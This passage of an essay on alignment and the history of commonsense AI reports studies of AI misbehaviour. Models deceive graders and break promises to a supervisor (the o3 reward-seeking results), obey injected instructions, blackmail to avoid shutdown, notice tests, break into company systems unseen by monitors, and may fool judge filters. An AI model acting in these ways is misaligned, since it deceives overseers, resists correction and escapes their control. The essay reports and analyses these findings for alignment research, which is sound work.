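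Some of the tasks are better evidence than others. The right answer to every question in Modus Tollens is "Yes", and most models scored close to either 100% or 0%. Models would produce the same result if they switched from habitually answering "Yes" to habitually answering "No", whether or not they were imitating human logic. Pattern Match Suppression is a little unfair, because it doesn't define what would count as unexpected.

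Prompt Injection is the most worrying of the eleven tasks. The smallest models couldn't do it. Larger ones learned to capitalise the sentence as asked, but still larger ones began to obey the instruction inside it. Every family of models got worse beyond a certain size. Apparently, improving at following instructions made them more likely to follow the wrong ones, which is a problem for a system that reads emails from other people.

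### Trends that turned round

The PaLM results come from *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022). The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. Performance still declined with size on four of the eleven tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose on the other, Repetitive Algebra.

Wei and colleagues suggested that distractor tasks could explain the reversals, though they didn't test this. They found that adding one worked example to the prompt ended the steady decline on all four remaining tasks. When they added step-by-step reasoning to the example, PaLM models of every size got almost everything right on Modus Tollens.

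Scores can rise at the end of the curve without the model having mastered the task. Wei and colleagues point out that the largest PaLM often did no better than the smallest, and that even the best model was near chance on the negated questions. They tested only four sizes of PaLM, so the evidence for a reversal sometimes comes from a single model.

GPT-4's results confirmed some of the reversals. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. GPT-4 was also nearly perfect on Modus Tollens, but it did worse than every version of GPT-3 on Memo Trap. Extending the early curves in 2022 would have given wrong predictions for most of these tasks, but scale did not fix all of them.

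Step-by-step reasoning helped PaLM, but it can also hurt performance. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the contest's idea to the computation a model uses while answering, and presents tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer. The researchers designed the tasks to produce this effect, so the results show that it exists but not how common it is.

### When a safety score measures capability

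If some problems shrink as models improve and others grow, developers need to know which kind a safety test measures. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on a wide range of safety tests with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. It found that scores on many of the tests correlated highly with both capability and the computation used in training. A company could therefore release a more capable model and present its higher safety score as progress on safety. The paper recommends tests whose results can be separated from general capability.

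The loss argument suggests which tests are likely to have this problem. A test of whether a model can identify wrong actions mainly measures knowledge, so scores should rise with scale. Scores should depend less on knowledge when a test gives the model a reason to do something wrong and records what it does.

Larger models have done worse on some tests. McKenzie and colleagues describe one, TruthfulQA, whose questions many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Larger models at first answered fewer of these questions correctly, as one would expect if they had learned the misconceptions better. Larger models also showed more social bias on questions where the context left the answer open. But training on human ratings later reversed the trend on misconceptions, so a bad trend in pretrained models needn't persist after further training.

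A safety test whose scores correlate highly with capability adds little to what developers already know from measuring capability, but that doesn't make it worthless. Capability may make models safer in some respects, for instance by helping them notice that a request would hurt someone.

### Pleasing the grader

A model could also do well on safety tests because it has worked out what they reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is normally hard to detect, because when the grader rewards what the developers want, serving one looks the same as serving the other.

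Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which aimed at capability and included no safety training. Their test of honesty went like this:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. They also described the reverse.
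2. A language model expanded each description into a large collection of documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The documents covered what the grader and the leadership wanted, and left out how AI models behaved, so that o3 would have no behaviour to copy.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of o3 on each collection.
4. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and was left with a coding task that it could finish only by breaking the promise.

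| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

For the early copy, the belief that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise. For the late copy, it multiplied them by

(0.87 / 0.13) / (0.09 / 0.91) ≈ 68

The late copy was also the more honest of the two when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so a developer who tested it only under that belief would have been pleased with the result.

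The researchers found the same tendency in harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference rather than users, the leadership or European law. Results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two of those three instead, so it is unlikely that later copies of the model were just better at absorbing documents. The increase in following the grader was clear on some coding tests and doubtful on others.

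All of this comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the public version of o3 also had safety training. Some evidence comes from other models. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tests. On one choice of coding style, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the shift from 2 points to 15.

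An attempt to reproduce the main result on another model failed. On 4 December 2026, vigji (2026), a participant in a training course, reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues had warned that their method took a lot of adjustment to work, and that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the tendency is absent or that the set-up is poor. Their result shows that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but how often it does so remains an open question.

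### How training can spread a trait nobody rewarded

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how reinforcement learning can make a trait more common although the grader never looks for it. They arrive at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form it is

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is the factor by which training multiplies the probability of that attempt, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance is positive when attempts with the trait have a higher average w than the others.

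Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of a model's attempts flatter the user. The grader ignores flattery, but these attempts happen to be better in some other way, so training multiplies their probability by 1.2 and leaves the others at 1. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032 and the average of w is 1.04, so flattery rises by about 3 percentage points, to 23%. After ten such rounds it would reach 61%. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their equation closely matched how traits changed in language models during training.

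Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers another mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The variety of training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests this may be because widely applicable habits of thought get reinforced in more situations.

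A small calculation shows why variety could matter. In it, a shortcut for one kind of task starts out a tenth as common as ordinary work, and trying to please the grader starts out a hundredth as common. Training runs for 20 rounds, and each round in which a strategy is useful multiplies its frequency relative to ordinary work by 1.2.

| Strategy | All 20 rounds on one kind of task | Two rounds on each of ten kinds |
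|---|---|---|
| Shortcut for one kind of task | 0.1 × 1.2²⁰ ≈ 3.8 | 0.1 × 1.2² ≈ 0.14 |
| Pleasing the grader | 0.01 × 1.2²⁰ ≈ 0.38 | 0.01 × 1.2²⁰ ≈ 0.38 |

The shortcut wins easily when training has one kind of task, but with ten kinds, pleasing the grader overtakes it, despite starting much rarer and gaining no more from any single round. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training lets reward-seeking take over even when it starts out very improbable.

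But this reasoning applies to any strategy that works everywhere, including doing what the user asked. Pleasing the grader gets more reward than honest work only where the grader rewards something the user wouldn't want, so careless grading may matter more than variety. OpenAI has some evidence that reinforcement learning can help. Its researchers added to a broader training programme a small amount of training on beneficial traits, set in realistic situations from fields such as health and law. The resulting model did better on dozens of tests, including tests of deception and of cheating for reward. A sceptic could object that a reward-seeking model would also do well on such tests. Researchers could settle this by applying Højmark and colleagues' method to the model before and after the training.

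### Size, pretraining and reinforcement learning

A change in a model's "scale" can mean several things. The contest mostly compared models of different sizes, and the larger ones had usually also used more computation. But McKenzie and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models at different points in pretraining. On Hindsight Neglect, the negated questions and Pattern Match Suppression, models of every size got worse as training went on, so more pretraining can produce inverse scaling even when a model's size stays the same.

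Later training can lessen these failures or make them worse. Training on human ratings improved answers about popular misconceptions, but it made the decline on Resisting Correction steeper, even though its purpose was to make models follow instructions. Højmark and colleagues compared copies of one model with the same size and pretraining, so the growth in reward-seeking they measured must have come from reinforcement learning. The contest's tasks test how a model responds to a prompt, not whose approval the response is aimed at, so its results are not evidence about that growth.

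The table below sorts the problems by what training does to them.

| Problem | Effect of training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary common sense | Pretraining rewards solving it | The loss argument, and rising scores on tests such as PIQA |
| Knowing what people value | Pretraining rewards solving it | The loss argument, and GPT-4's reasonable answers to moral questions |
| Acting on what people value | Ordinary pretraining is roughly neutral | Mostly the loss argument, though imitation may pass on some good habits |
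| Repeating popular misconceptions | Capability may worsen it | Larger models did worse on TruthfulQA, until training on human ratings reversed the trend |
| Obeying instructions hidden in a text | Capability may worsen it | Prompt Injection in every family of models that McKenzie and colleagues tested, though one worked example helped PaLM |
| Serving the grader instead of the developer | Reinforcement learning may worsen it | Højmark and colleagues' results on o3, though vigji found no effect in Olmo 3 |

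## What the cases share, where they differ, and what follows for alignment

Reward-seeking may be a lasting obstacle to alignment, or, like common sense, it may look fundamental only until somebody changes how models are trained. How reassuring this precedent is depends on what people had claimed about common sense, because some kinds of claim held up much worse than others.

| Case | Claim | Kind of claim | Test | What happened | What survived |
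|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | People must enter common sense by hand before a machine can learn by reading | Method necessity | The project itself | Cyc never reached the reading stage, and GPT-3 learned from text without it | A record of the reasons for each conclusion |
| Knowledge graphs | Text leaves out too much, so people must supply the rest | Method necessity | Human ratings of entries | GPT-3, with a filter, wrote a more accurate graph than people had | Entries that people can read and correct |
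| Winograd schemas | Statistics from text will not resolve the pronouns | Close to method necessity | 273 sentences | 90% by late 2019 | A pass does not show general understanding |
| HellaSwag and WinoGrande | Matching people would take far more data or computation | Difficulty | Questions filtered against language models | Models matched people, or nearly did, within four years | Doubts about what the scores measure |
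| Physical common sense | No model trained on text will know that an object moves with its table | Impossibility | LeCun's question, PIQA | GPT-4 knew it about a year later | The claim about meaning, and trouble with video and robot arms |
| False beliefs | GPT-3.5 does not really track what people believe | About one model | Altered stories | True of GPT-3.5, much less so of later models | Trouble with what others can see in pictures |
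| The car wash | Silly mistakes will continue until people program in some rules of the world | Method necessity | New easy questions | Mistakes became rarer, but strong models still made them in July 2026 | The claim is still open |
| The wish-granting machine | A usable account of human values will be very hard to get | Difficulty | GPT-4's moral judgements | Easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested | Getting a system to act on those values |
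| Inverse scaling | Larger models do worse on some tasks | An observed trend | Eleven contest tasks | Most trends turned round in a larger model | Some declines, and obedience to hidden instructions |

Claims that one method was necessary held up worst. Three of the four in the table proved wrong when a model learned from text what people or logic had supposedly been needed to provide. People tended to make such claims because they assumed a machine would have to do a task the way a person does. The favoured methods kept real advantages, but having advantages doesn't make a method necessary.

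People who said AI could never do something often kept the claim by changing what they said was impossible. Bender and Koller had said both that their octopus would eventually fail to pass as a human speaker and that it never understood any of the words it used. Once language models could answer ordinary questions about the physical world, only the second claim was left. Arguments about understanding aren't always a retreat from earlier claims, since Harnad's was about "real" understanding from the start.

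Claims of difficulty are harder to score because they rarely include a date. Davis and Marcus were right in 2015 that nobody had come close to a satisfactory commonsense reasoner, and that remained true for some years.

Systems also passed the tests well before their commonsense reasoning was reliable. RoBERTa scored 90% on the Winograd schemas in November 2019, but more than six years later, most of the models Opper tried wrongly answered that one should walk to the car wash. Kocijan and colleagues recall that at a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the challenge's creators whether passing it would be enough to convince them that a system was intelligent. The creators had assumed that a system with the knowledge to solve the schemas would also know much more and have some way of learning the rest.

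Still, the passes were informative. Anyone who dismissed the 2019 scores because the questions contained accidental clues would have been badly surprised by the progress of the next few years.

### Is alignment impossible?

Alignment has something that common sense never had, which is a mathematical proof that seems to rule it out. The best-known version comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021. They imagine a checker that takes any program and any input and always works out, in a finite time, whether running the program will harm people. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church had shown in 1936 that no general procedure can solve it for every program and input. The argument goes like this:

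1. Take any program T and any input I. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T finishes, then does something harmful.
2. Running T harms nobody, because it only computes. So HaltHarm does harm exactly when T finishes.
3. Ask the checker about HaltHarm. Its answer also tells you whether T finishes.
4. No program can tell you that in every case, so the checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that nobody can guarantee that it will stay contained.

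The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that works on *every* program. By Rice's theorem, a more general result, no program can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. One example in the paper is whether a program accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should. Programmers can still write a password checker and prove that it accepts exactly one password.

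A machine can be fully general in the mathematical sense, meaning it can run any program, and still be provably harmless, so this generality is not what causes the trouble. If you delete the harmful instruction from HaltHarm, it can still run every program, and by step 2 it harms nobody on any input. This helps little in practice, because a superintelligence that only computed and never affected anything would be useless.

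Alfonseca and colleagues also compare containment with the search for busy beavers, very small programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. They noted in 2016 that nobody knew whether about 40 of the five-state programs run forever. No general method can answer such questions, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof.

They had anticipated part of this reply. They wrote that computer scientists do verify particular programs, but only highly restricted ones, such as those that schedule trains. They argued that a machine meant to help with epidemics and poverty couldn't work under such restrictions. That may be right, but it is now a claim about difficulty. They also conceded that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, and that people sensibly use their phones anyway.

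Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result and argue that developers should build alignment in from the start instead of inspecting a finished system. If the parts are provably aligned, and the ways of combining them preserve this, then so is everything built from them. Checking a finished system by brute force is hopeless even when it is possible in principle. An input of 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of text, has

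2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

possible values, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Their simplest design is a filter. A judge program checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system releases a harmless stock answer instead. Every output the system releases is therefore one the judge accepts, whatever the model does. This works for any model that is certain to finish running. An AI agent, which runs a language model repeatedly in a loop, may not finish, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces it to stop.

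The guarantee is real but limited by the quality of the judge. They admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty. A judge that is right about ordinary cases can still fail against a system that searches for its mistakes, and one that sees a single output at a time could also approve every step of a harmful plan.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) renews the case for impossibility, combining Rice's theorem with Gödel's result that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some questions open. It concludes that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over all inputs. This is a convincing argument against a universal verifier that could certify any finished AI developers brought to it. But it has the same gap as Bar-Hillel's point about infinitely many facts, because developers need to establish safety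 only for the systems they build.

### Does alignment need a particular method?

A strict method-necessity claim about alignment might be that nobody can align a powerful AI without a formal theory of agency, a mathematical account of what it means for a system to have and pursue goals. Another might be that developers need full interpretability, the ability to read everything a network computes.

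Prominent pessimists tend to make a looser claim. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that direct attempts at a solution usually involve understanding much more about intelligence and how to craft it. They think scientists have made only a little progress on this in seventy years. Yudkowsky has also written that mathematics can't, even in principle, prove an AI safe, so he isn't demanding a proof.

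The history of common sense is a good reason to distrust the strict versions. Davis and Marcus had named researchers' poor understanding of everyday subjects as an obstacle, but models learned those subjects without researchers coming to understand them any better. Something similar has happened with alignment on a small scale. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that simple measures were very effective at changing how models behave. Many models of early 2025 were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Without needing a theory of agency, Leike's colleagues added some training examples, practice prompts and material for the model that scores answers, and this behavior fell to essentially zero in their tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on.

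But one argument for interpretability has no counterpart in the case for Cyc. You can find out whether a machine has common sense without knowing how it works, by asking it about the car wash. If a system might be behaving well only because it thinks someone is watching, you learn less by watching it more closely. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that a more capable model can do a better job of acting aligned in a test, but there is no clear reason it should also get better at not *thinking* about the fact that it is acting. Hubinger lists interpretability alongside eight other lines of work, so this is an argument that interpretability is useful. It would be an argument that interpretability is necessary only if all the other ways of checking failed.

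### How hard, and for which systems?

Most of the current disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Hubinger uses a scale drawn by a colleague, Chris Olah, that runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the mathematical problem P versus NP in between, in order of difficulty. Hubinger thinks alignment could well be as hard as Apollo, but is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

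One researcher has tried to place alignment on this scale by counting person-years, with chatbots doing much of the estimating. Making steam engines safe took roughly 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. Work on AI safety so far comes to somewhere between 3,600 and 27,000, with a middle estimate of 10,000. The researcher guesses that the job is 10 to 20% done. That would make the total

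10,000 / 0.2 = 50,000 to 10,000 / 0.1 = 100,000

person-years, which is more than steam engines needed and far less than Apollo. Nearly everything here depends on the guess about how much is done, and people are bad at such guesses, as Lenat and Feigenbaum were with Cyc.

Hubinger and Leike both think current models are fairly well aligned. Leike's best measure is automated auditing, in which one model tries to tempt another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. On this measure, Anthropic's late-2025 models did much better than those it had released that May, and OpenAI's and Google's models had improved too. Both also think the hard part lies ahead, and Leike describes the present as alignment "on easy mode". People can still read what a model did and tell whether it was bad, so they can correct it. They will often have no reliable way to tell when a system is much smarter than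 they are.

Leike and Hubinger differ in how worried they are about what comes next. Leike argues that researchers only have to build a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research, and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Since alignment research is their own field, they should be able to check the model's work. Hubinger likes this plan but points out that aligning the automated researcher may require solving some of the hard problems.

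Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea of using AI to solve alignment. They think an AI able to do so would be smart enough to be dangerous, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones even when nobody is trying to fool them. The disagreement is largely about whether people can check alignment research, and the evidence so far is mixed. Some parts of the field have clear measures of progress, but Leike reports that his team spent much of 2025 on methods for supervising difficult tasks without clear right answers and made little headway. Another problem, raised by one reader, is that copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, while human researchers make different ones and catch each other's.

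Others think the answer depends on how quickly alignment improves or how much effort people put into it. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not quickly enough to match the higher stakes. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%.

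Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise Yudkowsky and Soares's book for making claims that no evidence could disprove. That is a fair worry about any claim that a problem is hard when the claim comes without a date or a test. It applies less to Hubinger, who at the start of 2024 gave a 5 to 10% chance that pretraining alone would produce catastrophic misalignment. He lowered the figure to 1 to 5% after larger models turned out to be predictors without goals of their own.

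### What a precedent does to a probability

Suppose you have no view of your own about whether alignment is fundamentally hard, and you hear that many experts are confident it is. How far this should move you depends on how often experts are confident about problems that turn out not to be hard. In terms of odds,

odds afterwards = odds before × P(confident experts | hard) / P(confident experts | not hard)

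Suppose experts would be this confident 90% of the time when a problem is truly hard and 10% of the time when it isn't. Their confidence is then nine times as likely if the problem is hard, so even odds that the problem is hard become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

Now you learn about common sense. Experts were confident that machines couldn't get it from text, and they were wrong. If that raises your 10% to 45%, the ratio falls from nine to two, and even odds become only 2 to 1, or 67%. All these numbers are invented, and the result also depends on where you start:

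| Your view before hearing the experts | If the ratio is 9 | If the ratio is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% likely to be hard | 69% | 33% |
| 50% | 90% | 67% |
| 80% | 97% | 89% |

One precedent can hardly justify lowering the ratio from nine to two. If your 10% came from experts being wrongly confident about one of ten earlier problems that proved tractable, adding common sense makes it two of eleven, or 18%. The ratio then falls to about five, and even odds become 83%. You would need about six such precedents to lower the ratio to two.

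Common sense is also a selected example, which people bring up because it yielded to large language models. Someone making the opposite case could look for a problem that stayed hard. They could also use the history of common sense itself, since Minsky, Lenat and Feigenbaum were confident optimists about it and were wrong for decades.

The calculation also discounts only one kind of evidence, experts' confidence itself. Experts are sometimes confident that something is impossible or very hard because they can't see how anyone would do it. When Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern doubted in 2012 that statistics could resolve the pronouns in their test sentences, their doubt mostly reflected what they could imagine at the time.

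An argument that names a mechanism is different, because experts' past mistakes don't refute it. The fate of the Winograd schemas doesn't answer the claim that training can't correct bad conduct the grader doesn't notice. An answer has to show that the grader will notice, or that something else will correct the conduct. Such arguments can still be wrong. Reporting bias was supposed to keep common sense out of reach of models trained on text. That argument failed because text contains indirect clues to facts nobody states, and there is a good deal of evidence that models use them.

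### Does the comparison hold?

Several things made common sense an easier problem to solve. Training on text encouraged it, because a model predicts text better when it can use everyday facts, such as that a large trophy won't fit in a small suitcase. Failures were easy to see and did almost no harm, and researchers could always try again. Alignment has some of these advantages today but may lose them as systems become more capable.

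Pretraining rewards knowledge of what people value, but hardly rewards acting on it. Developers compensate with further training that rewards good conduct directly, and Leike's results suggest that this works quite well for conduct that developers can recognise. Højmark and colleagues' experiments on o3 suggest that some of this good conduct may be aimed at getting the grader's approval.

Hubinger worries most about training AI systems to pursue a goal in the world for months, for instance by running a business. Companies want such systems, but developers have barely begun this kind of training. A system does better at these tasks if it gathers money and influence and avoids being switched off, so training would reward those habits. Enough of this training might produce a system with consistent long-term goals of its own, which would have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody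 changed those goals. In early 2024 Hubinger gave a 20 to 25% chance that this would end in catastrophe. The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from useful habits to goals of the system's own, and there is little evidence for or against it. If the argument is right, though, the training objective would go from being roughly neutral for alignment to working against it, which never happened with common sense.

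The failures are still mostly visible. Hubinger notes that models caught misbehaving have tended to write down their reasons plainly, and that testers can draw out the behaviour with invented scenarios. But some models can tell when they are being tested. Leike's team found and removed one set of training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice tests. The model then became less suspicious of tests and also behaved better, so Leike thinks test awareness has a fairly small effect on the scores. The cases where Claude models broke into real companies' systems are less reassuring. They were more serious than a wrong pronoun, and monitors reading Mythos 5's reasoning for signs of sabotage would have missed the failure.

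Hubinger expects misconduct to become harder to see. A language model can play many characters, and training favours the ones that do well. A weak model plays a scheming superintelligence badly, so today's misaligned characters are crude, like the blackmailing computers of fiction. A stronger model could play the schemer convincingly, and training might then favour it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI may never do anything unmistakably alarming while still too weak to be dangerous. The Anthropic researcher Sam Marks has raised the more hopeful possibility that models may start deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct them. The incidents so far fit this possibility better, but they don't prove that the last warning will come in time.

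The chance to try again may matter most. If each attempt at a problem has a 30% chance of success, independent of the others, ten attempts give a

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

chance that at least one succeeds. Research on common sense had hundreds of attempts, and after the failed contest of 2016 everyone simply went back to work. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment won't be like this. Developers have to align an AI before it is able to kill them or resist correction, and the alignment then has to hold afterwards, in conditions they could never fully test.

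Yudkowsky's favourite comparison is with space probes. In November 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. They had planned for mistakes, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction.

Critics such as Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, reply that people will learn a great deal from trial and error on weaker systems. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that they will learn something, but he questions whether it will be enough. Leike is hopeful about this because the path from current models to an automated researcher looks gradual, so developers can adjust their methods as they go. The kind of failure also matters, because people can still correct a system that cheats on its tasks or misunderstands its instructions, but not one that takes control. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest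 if failed alignment usually means a system taking control, and nobody knows how often it would.

Even where people can try again, they need to know whether the last attempt worked, and the history of common sense gives optimists reason to be cautious about that. Automated auditing is a proxy test, and Leike himself calls it very imperfect. Developers also use its results to decide what to change in the next model, so scores may improve partly because the remaining faults are ones the audit doesn't detect. HellaSwag went wrong in a similar way. Its filtering removed every clue that BERT could find, but later models found others.

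Hubinger proposes checking the tests on "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately misaligned in a known way. If an audit misses the fault they planted, they have found a weakness in the audit. The method has a limit familiar from HellaSwag, since a fault that researchers know how to build may be easier to find than one that a more capable model develops on its own.
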